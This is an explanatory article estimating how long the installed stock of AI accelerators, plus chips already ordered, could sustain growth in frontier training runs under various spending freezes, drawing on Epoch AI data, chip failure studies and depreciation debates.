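# How long existing AI chips could sustain larger training runs if spending froze

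## What a spending freeze would and would not stop

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies have trained each generation of their largest models with several times more computation than the last, mostly by buying more chips. Purchases could stall if investors doubted the returns, governments restricted sales, or the companies agreed to slow down. The chips already in data centres would still work, and their owners could use more of them to train a single model, for longer. A freeze would therefore slow the growth of AI training only after a delay. The length of the delay depends on how many chips exist, how fast they go out of service and how many one developer can bring together.

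### Chips, operations and training runs

AI chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of AI. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of AI's near future, explains that most of this arithmetic consists of steps that do not depend on one another, so a chip that performs thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known accelerators; others include Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Developers use these chips for research, for training models and for running finished models for customers, according to *AI Chip Users* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that produces most of the public estimates in this field.

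A model is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, which lasts weeks or months, accelerators repeatedly pass text or other data through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the parameters to reduce it. Researchers measure the size of a run by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data takes six FLOP per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. It has 405 billion parameters, so the rule gives roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

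Accelerators differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Nvidia lists the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers, but this figure assumes that half of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. Without that shortcut, the H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers.

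Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of deliveries, rates every chip by its 8-bit speed relative to the H100. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as 2.3 million H100e. The choice of number format seldom changes these ratios, because most chips double their speed when the numbers halve in length. The format does matter when converting H100e into FLOP. The value of 10^15 FLOP per second per H100e suits 16-bit training, and a developer that trained entirely in 8-bit numbers could get up to twice as many operations from the same chips. The unit is also based on rated speed, so it does not account for differences in memory and networking that affect real work.

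### How fast training has grown

The computation used to train frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (last updated November 2026). A separate Epoch AI summary gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold a year.

Older estimates are slightly lower. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI recommended a figure of 4 to 5 times a year. The range partly reflects which models and dates are included. Training compute grew about 4.2 times a year after 2018 for the ten largest models of any kind, and about 5 times a year after mid-2020 for the largest language models. The growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 fits this range. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year from there would put the largest model of March 2023 between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25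 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released that month, took 2 × 10^25.

Developers paid for this growth because larger training runs produced better models. The same analysis attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the preceding decade to larger scale. Epoch AI found that, since 2018, the number of chips in a run has grown by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of a run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. (These multiply to about 3.6, short of the measured 4.2, because developers disclose different facts about different models.) On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, faster chips for just over a quarter, and longer runs, the only source that required no new hardware, for about a third.

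*Trends in AI* reports that the cost of training is rising 3.5 times a year, and that the computing performance a dollar buys has risen 1.49 times a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates give about 5.2 times a year, close to the growth in training compute, though they cover different periods. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found slower growth in cost, 2.4 times a year since 2016. Their estimate includes only the share of the hardware's life that each run used up, and chips were still among the largest expenses. On either measure, cheaper computation alone would have delivered a small part of the historical growth.

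### Three kinds of freeze

"Freeze" can mean several things, and they leave very different fleets behind. An identity, an equation that holds by definition, keeps them apart:

*next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − retirement rate) + additions*

The stock is all the accelerators that are powered and usable at a given time. It passed 15 million H100e around the start of 2026, if the cumulative deliveries in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* are a rough guide. The retirement rate is the fraction of the stock that leaves service in a year, for any reason. Additions are the new chips that operators switch on.

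Flat spending means buyers spend as much as they did last year. Replacement-only spending means they buy just enough capacity to replace what retires. A purchase stop means they order nothing.

A hypothetical fleet of 100 units shows the gap between yearly losses and yearly additions. The fleet loses 10% a year, or 10 units. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips grew roughly 6 times in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At a steady 2.5 times a year, the latest year's sales make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold, so the example assumes that 60 of the 100 units were added last year.

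| Case | Additions in year 1 | Fleet after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze (additions grow 2.5 times a year) | 150 | 240 | 591 | 1,469 |
| Flat spending, 49% more performance per dollar each year | 89 | 179 | 295 | 464 |
| Flat spending, no gain in performance per dollar | 60 | 150 | 195 | 236 |
| Replacement-only spending | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Purchase stop | 0 | 90 | 81 | 73 |

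Flat spending is by far the mildest case. In the example, the fleet nearly triples in two years, because last year's budget was already large relative to the installed fleet and because each dollar now buys more performance. Further gains in performance per dollar are less certain. It barely moved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so a freeze of a year or two might or might not include such a jump. Chip designers also fund new generations from revenue, and they may slow down if the market stops growing. Even without any gain in performance per dollar, the fleet doubles within about two years.

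Keeping the fleet at its current size costs little by comparison. In the example, buyers need 10 units in the first year to replace retired chips, which at the improved price would cost about 11% of what they spent last year. If they bought nothing, the fleet would shrink only by the chips retired, a small difference for the first year or two.

Machines already on order would also keep arriving for a while after new orders stopped. Epoch AI estimated in a 2025 article on lead times that buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year and building a data centre takes one to two years.

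In all three cases, "spending" means buying new accelerators. Payments for power, salaries and rent continue. This matters because Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. A developer that stopped paying rent would lose its machines at once, but the fleet would not shrink, and the owner would look for another customer.

### From a fleet to a training run

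A second identity connects the fleet to the size of one training run:

*run size = stock × run share × peak speed × utilisation × duration*

Run share is the fraction of the world's fleet that the run uses while it lasts. Peak speed is 10^15 operations a second for each H100e. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak the run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another.

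Suppose the world had 100,000 H100e and one developer used 10,000 of them for 90 days at 40% utilisation. The cluster's peak speed would be 10,000 × 10^15, or 10^19, operations a second, and at 40% utilisation it would deliver 4 × 10^18. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the run would total about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, somewhat more than the estimate for GPT-4.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s for 72 days, according to Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of whether scaling could continue to 2030. At full speed, those chips would have performed about 10 × 10^25 operations in that time. The run used 4 × 10^25, which implies utilisation of about 40%.

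If purchases stop in the invented world, the developer can still double the run by raising its share of the fleet from a tenth to a fifth, and double it again by training for 180 days instead of 90. If its engineers also lift utilisation from 40% to 50%, the run is five times as large as before, about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That equals a full year of growth at the historical rate, achieved without new chips. The next year is much harder, because getting another factor of five from the developer's share of the fleet alone would take every accelerator in the world.

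### A flow and a stock

Training runs use the existing stock of chips, which is everything bought so far minus what has been retired. A spending freeze would immediately cut the capacity bought each year but leave that stock almost unchanged at first, so it would affect training only after a delay.

For most of the recent past, developers did not need to give their largest runs a greater share of existing chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found in 2025 that the computing power occupied by frontier runs grew about 2.4 times a year, while the world's total of Nvidia chips grew about 2.3 times. The largest runs therefore used a roughly constant share of the fleet, and most of the remaining growth in training compute came from longer training. Epoch AI also notes that runs can outgrow the fleet only by taking a larger fraction of it, which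 cannot continue indefinitely. In its article on lead times, however, it guessed that developers could sustain growth of 5 times a year for another one to two years by shifting more of their computing power to training, even as investment in new capacity slowed.

There may be a precedent for enlarging training runs with existing hardware. Frontier training compute grew faster before about 2018 than after it. One explanation Epoch AI offers is that early experiments were small relative to the hardware that existed, so researchers could enlarge them quickly with machines they already had, until runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, and the date of the slowdown depends on which models are included. If the explanation is right, growth slowed but did not stop when idle capacity ran short.

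The useful quantity is headroom, the factor by which the largest run could still grow on the installed stock alone. With a fleet of constant size it is the product of three ratios: the highest attainable run share over the present one, the longest practical duration over the present one, and the best achievable utilisation over the present one. Because training grows by multiplication, the division that turns headroom into time uses logarithms:

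*years of continued growth = log(headroom) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)*

If the developer in the invented world can use half the fleet, double its training time and reach 50% utilisation, its headroom is 5 × 2 × 1.25, or 12.5 times. That lasts about 1.6 years if training compute grows 5 times a year, and about 1.8 years if it grows 4 times a year.

These figures assume that spending only replaces lost chips, so the fleet stays the same size. If purchases stopped entirely, the loss rate in the table would shorten the 1.6 years to about 1.5. The difference is small because the fleet shrinks slowly compared with demand, which grows fivefold every year. If spending stayed flat while chips improved, the 1.6 years would lengthen to about 2.3.

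Errors in any one estimate also have a limited effect, because the time left depends on the logarithm of the headroom. If training runs grow fivefold a year, a count of the world's chips that was wrong by a factor of two would shift the answer by a little over five months.

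## How many chips are installed and how many would still arrive

By the end of 2025, companies and governments had bought AI chips with a combined computing power of about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of those chips were running, because operators need time to install new machines and connect them to power. About 16 million H100e were running at that date if installation lags sales by one quarter, or about 12 million if it lags by two.

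The gap between computing power sold and computing power running is wide because sales grow so fast. If the total sold triples in a year, it grows by almost a third every quarter, so even a three-month delay between sale and first use leaves a fifth to a quarter of that total not yet running.

There is little direct evidence on the delay. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it, and by late 2025 it said this took weeks. The true lag behind sales is probably longer than CoreWeave's, because Nvidia may record a sale when it ships to the firms that assemble servers, before any data centre has the chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) models a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, with a middle value of about one quarter. Given that range, 16 million is the better guess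 for the end of 2025, and 12 million is close to the pessimistic end.

### Growth in 2026

Sales have kept climbing. Epoch AI reports on its *AI chips* page that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. A Russian news item on the finding, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. The quarterly sales in an Epoch AI table add up to 12.6 million H100e by mid-2025, which would put the total at about 33 million by mid-2026. Allowing for a lag of one or two quarters, between 20 and 26 million of those were running.

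Growth was faster over a longer period. From a trend fitted to quarterly sales since 2022, Epoch AI estimated that sales grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Much of this growth came from the surge of 2023, and the factor since 2024 has been closer to 2.5. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recently begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had booked no revenue from it by the end of its July quarter.

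Google's purchases show no sign of slowing. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter and up from about 0.8 million a year earlier.

### How the count works and where it could be wrong

Chip companies seldom publish the number of units they sell, so Epoch AI estimates it, mostly from revenue. Nvidia accounts for more than 13 million of the 20 million H100e. Its revenue from AI computing products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 was $102.3 billion, nearly all of it from hardware. Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, using management's remarks to investors, and then divides each part by an estimated average price. For the H100 and the similar H200, for example, it uses a price range of $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024.

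Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the equivalent of 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, both excluding China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If Huang's round numbers are right, the Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low. Each Blackwell GPU counts as roughly 2.5 H100e, so the net shortfall is around 0.9 million H100e, or about 5% of the world total at the time.

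The estimate for Amazon erred in the other direction. Amazon had published little about its Trainium chips, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) based its estimate on two large data centres that serve Anthropic. It assumed that these probably held about half of all Trainium2 chips, and estimated a total of 2 to 3 million by the end of 2025. Amazon later disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million by early 2026. Some of the difference may be chips that Amazon had received but not yet switched on. If the whole difference is error, the central estimate was too high by about 1.1 million chips, or 0.7 million H100e, which almost cancels the shortfall for Nvidia.

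Epoch AI estimates Google's chip numbers from Broadcom's revenue, a model of what a TPU costs to make, and reports of Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put it at about 800,000. This disagreement hardly matters here, because Huawei's sales that year came to only about half a million H100e.

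For most chip types, the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval is twice the bottom. The total should be more reliable because some errors offset one another, but a wrong assumption about Blackwell prices would affect a large part of it. The count also leaves out smaller chipmakers and doesn't subtract chips that have gone out of service, though neither omission can be large yet. All the chips in the quarterly table sold before 2024 amount to about 1.6 million H100e, so scrapping them all would lower the end-2025 total by only 8%.

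The number of chips running is harder to confirm, because outsiders can find only part of the fleet. Epoch AI's site-by-site research, *AI data centers*, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power at 86 sites in September 2026. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026*, which relies on public disclosures, has located 460,904 working Hopper GPUs, just over a tenth of the 4 million that Huang says Nvidia has sold. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports that Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* gives a figure of 17.1 million H100e. The article also cites growth of 3.3 times a year, which suggests that Stanford used Epoch AI's data rather than making its own count.

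H100e is also an imperfect unit because it leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter greatly for serving users. By an index that includes both, the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1). *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* attributes the difference from growth in H100e mainly to Blackwell chips, which supply about 73% of this capacity but only 50% of peak arithmetic. The index is theoretical, and in a test with one large model, a Blackwell system reached about half the predicted output. But if Blackwell's advantage holds in practice, developers could move more customer traffic to the newest chips during a freeze and free older ones for training.

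### Chips already on their way

How long chips would keep arriving after orders stopped depends on the lead time, the delay between deciding to expand and having the new capacity ready. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how lead time varies with the size of a developer's investment in computing.

| Main constraint on expansion | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
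| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These are typical values. Meta needed six months to add 10,000 GPUs to one of its research clusters, in line with the estimate, but some projects go much faster. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a year or two is more usual. Chip factories are slow partly because ASML, which makes much of their most important equipment, takes 12 to 18 months to deliver it.

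Only the top two rows cover chips that exist or will soon exist, and renting does not change the size of the fleet. Buying takes about six months, and installation takes another three to six. If sellers still deliver existing orders and customers pay for them, a freeze on new purchases would have little effect on the running fleet for the first nine to twelve months.

At the end of 2025, between 4 and 8 million H100e had left the seller but were not yet running, depending on the installation lag. These would come into use under any freeze on purchases, because buyers had already paid for or at least accepted them. Suppliers also had unfilled orders. No public source gives the total, but a half-year lead time implies a backlog of about half a year of deliveries, or roughly 6.7 million H100e at the average pace of 2025. The real backlog was probably larger because orders were rising.

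How many of those orders would survive depends on the cause of the freeze. If investors lost confidence, signed contracts would remain in force, although buyers might pay to cancel or renegotiate them. A government ban on deliveries could void them all at once. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, so their decisions would largely determine how many orders survived.

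Announced projects are a much weaker guide to what would arrive. Air Street Press tracks public plans for systems that combine Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's own processors. On 1 July 2026 it counted 100,128 of these GPUs in operation, 308,640 in installation and 1.66 million in announcements only. Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, more than the index contains across all three stages, so the index must be missing most of the chips that large private buyers have installed. Its figures therefore don't show that only 5% of the Blackwell chips sold were running. The announcement figures are more useful for showing how far public plans exceed actual hardware. The largest entry, a Saudi project by the company HUMAIN, is for "up to" 600,000 GPUs.

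OpenAI has publicly signed long-term contracts for 26 gigawatts of computing capacity, about 14 times the 1.9 gigawatts it was using at the end of 2025, and Anthropic has signed for 6 gigawatts. OpenAI's total includes 10 gigawatts of custom Broadcom chips that have not yet shipped in volume. If companies stopped buying chips, most of these deals would presumably end, because suppliers have not made the chips yet. Even if spending stayed flat, buyers could hardly fulfil the contracts on schedule.

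Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that hundreds of large data centres are under construction. If chip purchases stopped, many would open without chips. They could still help, because some delivered chips are waiting for space and electricity. AI data centres need far more power than their chips alone. Business Today reports Stanford's figures for late 2025 as 29.6 gigawatts for the sites and 11.8 for the chips inside. Continuing construction during a freeze would let operators install those waiting chips sooner, but it wouldn't add any beyond those already delivered.

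### Flat spending and a purchase stop compared

How much the fleet would grow under flat spending follows from how fast the stock was growing beforehand. If it grew by a factor *g* in the last year, that year's additions make up a fraction 1 − 1/*g* of the stock, and level additions then give:

*stock after n years ÷ stock at the freeze = 1 + n × (1 − 1/g)*

The stock roughly tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100e, so about 13.3 million were new. Adding the same number in each of the next three years would bring the total to 33, 47 and then 60 million. The stock would grow by factors of 1.67, 1.4 and 1.29, before any retirements or improvements in chips. Growth slows because a fixed addition is a smaller share of a larger stock. Level additions can at most double the stock in the first year, however fast it grew before the freeze.

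A freeze that began in mid-2026 would start from slower growth and a larger stock. With *g* at 2.6 and 33 million H100e already sold, cumulative sales would grow by factors of 1.62, 1.38 and 1.28 in the first, second and third years, reaching about 94 million H100e.

These results depend on whether "flat" means repeating the past year's total or holding the latest quarter's rate, which is higher because the market has been growing. Buyers took about 3.9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025. Four such quarters would add 15.6 million in a year instead of 13.3 million, raising the first-year factor to 1.78.

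If performance per dollar also kept improving by 49% a year, the 20 million would become about 40 million after one year and 114 million after three. Buyers could not get this improvement just by choosing better among the chips on sale in late 2025. In the fourth quarter they spent about $32 billion on Nvidia's GB300, the newest Blackwell system, and $15.5 billion on the older GB200, according to Epoch AI. The GB300 delivers about a third more rated computing power per dollar, but spending all the GB200 money on it instead would have increased the total computing power bought that quarter by only about 6%.

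Google's TPU v6e appears to offer about 2.5 times the GB300's performance per dollar, but the comparison uses the price Google pays its supplier, and an outside customer would pay more. Sustaining an improvement of 49% a year would therefore depend mainly on Rubin and later generations.

If purchases stopped, the running fleet would also grow at first, until the chips already on their way had arrived. The next table shows the fleet from the end of 2025. It assumes an installation lag of one quarter and, where suppliers fill existing orders, half a year of deliveries at the 2025 pace. It leaves out retirements and better chips.

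| Millions of H100e running | At the freeze | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat spending | 16 | 30 | 43 | 57 |
| Purchase stop, existing orders filled | 16 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Purchase stop, existing orders cancelled | 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If spending stays flat, the running fleet grows by a factor of almost 1.9 in the first year, faster than the 1.67 for chips sold, because operators are also installing the backlog from before the freeze. If purchases stop but existing orders are filled, the fleet after a year is only 10% smaller than under flat spending. With a lag of two quarters, the fleet would start at 12 million chips and reach about 27 million after a year in both cases, because every chip switched on that year would have been ordered before the freeze. Someone watching the running fleet would need most of a year to tell a complete halt in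 orders from steady buying.

After that the two cases diverge quickly, and by the third year flat spending produces a fleet twice as large. It also costs far more. According to Epoch AI, total spending on AI infrastructure, including chips, buildings and equipment, was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and companies that froze spending at that level would have to find that much money every year. If they could not, the fleet would end up somewhere between the first two rows of the table.

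## How fast the fleet would shrink and lose value

The estimate that 27 million H100e would be running a year after purchases stop assumes that no chips break and that owners don't unplug working ones. Both happen, and people use "depreciation" to mean either one, or the decline in a chip's value on its owner's books.

Published estimates of a chip's life range from under two years to more than eight, largely because they measure different things. Physical failure means that a chip no longer computes, and only failure removes chips from the fleet regardless of what their owners want. Accounting depreciation is the schedule on which a company writes down the chip's value in its books. Obsolescence means that the chip still works, but newer ones do the same job so much more cheaply that its owner would rather use the space and power for them.

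### How often chips fail

The most commonly quoted failure rate for AI chips, 9% a year, appears to come from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected (about one every three hours). Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and 58.7% to GPUs.

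Shilov, a writer for the technology site Tom's Hardware, used this log to estimate an annual failure rate. He counted the 148 interruptions that Meta attributed to faulty GPUs and the 72 that it attributed to their memory. Dividing the total of 220 by the run's 16,384 GPUs gives 1.3% in 54 days, or about 9% a year. Shilov multiplied the annual rate by three to get a 27% loss after three years; compounding gives 25%. In December 2025 Duffy, in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*, quoted the data scientist David Bader as saying that about 9% of GPUs fail in a year, compared with 5% of ordinary processors. Her article gives no source for the 9% figure, but it matches Shilov's.

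The calculation counts every interruption as a dead GPU. The chips in a training run work in step, so a single GPU that stops responding can halt thousands of others, even if it works again a minute later. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates failures after which training can resume on the same machines from those that require a reset, a repair or a replacement. Memory errors are often in the first group, because the software can close off the damaged memory and keep using the rest. The paper cites two studies in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and 73% of failures on 256 GPUs. If those shares applied to Meta's GPU faults, the 9% would fall to about 7% or 2.5%, which would still include GPUs that only needed a reset or repair.

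Records from other clusters also suggest that few incidents destroy a chip. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) examined errors on Delta, a supercomputer with 206 servers of Nvidia's Ampere generation, where engineers reset the whole server when a GPU is faulty. Delta lost 320 GPU-hours to all the errors combined, less than two weeks of one GPU's time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted about 55,000 incidents in three months of training jobs. About half a percent were GPU memory errors or unavailable GPUs, while 17% were engineers stopping a job to change its code or data. The true share of hardware incidents is higher, because hardware surely caused some of the incidents in other categories, such as the 36% that appeared as errors in Nvidia's software.

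*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which analyzes training on 504 GPUs, explains that operators remove machines that have become slow or that they merely distrust, as well as machines that have failed. Counting removals therefore doesn't give the number of failures.

Meta has since published data from a larger job. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 log works out to 3.8, based on eight GPUs per server. GPU memory and faulty GPU computation caused 31% of the newer interruptions, so Shilov's method would give an annual GPU failure rate of about 3.3%. Counting every fault in a category that covers both GPUs and storage drives would raise it to about 5%.

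GPUs may not have become as reliable as this suggests. Meta credits part of the improvement to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs", which prevents further interruptions but also takes those GPUs out of training. Salpekar and colleagues also estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes, which is nearly three times as many interruptions per server. If GPUs caused the same share of those, the annual figure would be back at 9%. On the other hand, one bad machine can interrupt a run many times. Meta traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers.

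### What six years of use did to Titan

A better way to measure failure is to track individual chips until they fail, which takes years. The longest large record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran 18,688 Nvidia GPUs between 2012 and 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers the 19,319 GPUs that Titan's operators installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220 failed, either through memory errors or by losing contact with the rest of the machine. The other 15,099 were still working when the record ended or when the operators removed them.

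Titan kept its 18,688 GPU slots filled for more than six years, a total of over 110,000 GPU-years. The 4,220 failures, plus a small number among GPUs installed later, come to roughly 4% a year. The rate would have been higher if the operators had not installed more than 10,000 newer GPUs from 2016 on, replacing many old ones that might have failed later.

Lost connections were most common after about three and a half years of service. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* traces the failures, which began in 2016, to corrosion in a resistor on the GPU boards. The hidden defect in this cheap part therefore did more damage than wear in the processors.

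Heat made failures more common. Titan's cabinets drew in cold air at the bottom, and *SSH-Net* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, finds that GPUs in the top section were less likely to survive than those in the bottom. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads the published survival curves as showing that more than 95% of GPUs in the bottom section survived three years. After six years, more than 90% survived in the coolest positions and more than 60% in the warmest. Oak Ridge also found that GPUs failed more often where job scheduling kept them busier, which matters for AI because training keeps chips under heavy load for months.

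Titan's chips were much simpler than today's, and newer ones may be less reliable. According to a production study that Kim and colleagues cite, an H100 with 96 gigabytes of memory has uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as its predecessor, an A100 with 40 gigabytes. The larger memory could explain much of the difference, and these errors are not permanent failures, but they are a reason not to assume that Titan's 4% is an upper limit.

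### What a three-year freeze would leave

If a constant fraction *f* of the chips fails each year, the fraction that survives *n* years is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The table applies three failure rates to a purchase freeze starting at the end of 2025. The last column starts with the 16 million H100e running at that time and adds the 10.7 million already delivered or on order, assuming these arrive half a year into the freeze on average.

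| Yearly failures | Surviving after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | H100e running after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 94% | 91% | 24.5 million |
| 9% | 91% | 83% | 75% | 20.5 million |
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 14.3 million |

At a 9% annual failure rate, the fleet would still be more than a quarter larger after three years than when the freeze began, because more chips would arrive from the pipeline than would fail. Even at 20%, it would be only about a tenth smaller.

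The evidence supports a figure between those in the first two rows, at least for the first few years. The 20% row shows what would happen if repair broke down. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failures of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, many of which the vendor had to repair. Without repairs, even the lower rate would remove 22% of the hardware in a year, but IBM's clusters keep running because repaired machines return to service.

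Repair therefore matters more than the failure rate alone. The share of machines out of service at any time is roughly the failure rate multiplied by the repair time. At a failure rate of 5% a month, that share is about 2.5% if repairs take two weeks and about 15% if they take three months. *SIGMA* (2025), an account of a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators, identifies the outside accelerator supplier's servicing schedule as the main limit on repair time. The cluster's own staff had much more control over the rest of the process, and cut the average time to return a machine to service from 56 hours to 5 within six months.

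A purchase freeze could lengthen repairs, since vendors often repair a server by fitting a new GPU. If the freeze also barred replacements, operators would have to take working GPUs from servers with other faults. Many operators already keep spare servers. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a paper on an openly documented language model, reports four spares for every 60 servers in use. A reserve of that size would cover about two years of failures at 3% a year, but less than one year at 9%.

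The other parts of a data centre are easier to keep going. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese cloud company Alibaba that put the failure rate of links between servers and their network switches at 0.057% a month, or about 0.7% a year. The switches suffer serious errors and crashes at a similar rate. Storage drives, cables, pumps and fans are ordinary industrial goods that would still be on sale during a freeze on accelerators. But a fault in one of these parts can idle eight expensive GPUs at once. In Meta's larger job, a firmware bug in storage drives was a growing cause of interruptions. Given Titan's experience, cooling deserves the most care, and operators could also run chips a little slower to keep them cooler.

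All three rows wrongly assume that an old chip is as likely to fail as a new one. The error matters because the fleet is young. After the growth of 2025, about two-thirds of it was less than a year old and very little dated from before 2024, so hardly anyone has seen how large numbers of modern accelerators behave after three years. New hardware can also have early faults, which operators learn to deal with. On the *SIGMA* cluster, the longest run of a large job without a failure rose from 24 hours in one month to 80 hours four months later.

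After the early faults, losses would probably be lowest in the first two years of a freeze and could then rise as most of the fleet aged together. A hidden defect like the one in Titan's resistors would be worse than gradual wear. Nvidia's Blackwell generation provides about half of the world's peak AI arithmetic, so one bad component in it could damage a large part of the fleet within months. Nothing suggests that Blackwell has such a defect, but Titan's would not have been apparent after three years either.

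### How long the accountants say chips last

A company that buys a chip spreads its cost over the chip's expected useful life when calculating profit. A $30,000 chip reduces reported profit by $5,000 a year on a six-year schedule and by $10,000 a year on a three-year one. A longer schedule therefore raises reported profits now and lowers them later, but doesn't change the cash already spent.

Cloud companies have lengthened their depreciation schedules. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) reports that Amazon moved its servers from three years to four in January 2020, and that by 2023 Amazon, Google and Microsoft all used six. A corrected version from theCUBE Research, which produced the analysis, says that Amazon uses six years for networking equipment and five for servers. Microsoft discloses only a range of two to six years. According to *GPU Useful Life*, an anonymous research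 page, Amazon went from six years to five in January 2025. Among specialist GPU rental companies, CoreWeave uses six years, Lambda five and Nebius four. These schedules cover servers in general, and companies began lengthening them before the surge in AI spending.

The investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, argued in November 2025 that such schedules are too long. *What happens to old AI chips* (Ma, 2025) reports that he called the practice "one of the most common frauds in the modern era" and estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

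The research firm Alpine Macro replied that old chips stay useful. Better software can make Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Demand for running finished models is growing, and this work seldom needs the newest hardware. Chinese buyers, who can't get enough advanced chips, also want the older ones. SiliconANGLE similarly describes a chip spending two years training models, two years serving users in real time, and two more on less urgent work. It nevertheless expects the big cloud companies to settle on a useful life of five years because new generations now arrive quickly.

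In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar doubts that the cascade can absorb so many chips. Nvidia sells more than $115 billion of data-centre hardware a year, but the market for used chips is much smaller, and its buyers need their own power and cooling. Each new generation also lowers the price of the last. Kshirsagar concludes that old chips will sell, but at prices too low to justify a life of five or six years.

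Fortune (2026) reports an estimate that supports Burry's side. Brightman, an analyst, calculates that an H100 earned $36,000 in its second year but would lose more than $4,400 in its fourth, and he puts the economic life of AI hardware at about three years. He considers that life over when revenue no longer covers running costs, the cost of capital and the yearly share of the purchase price.

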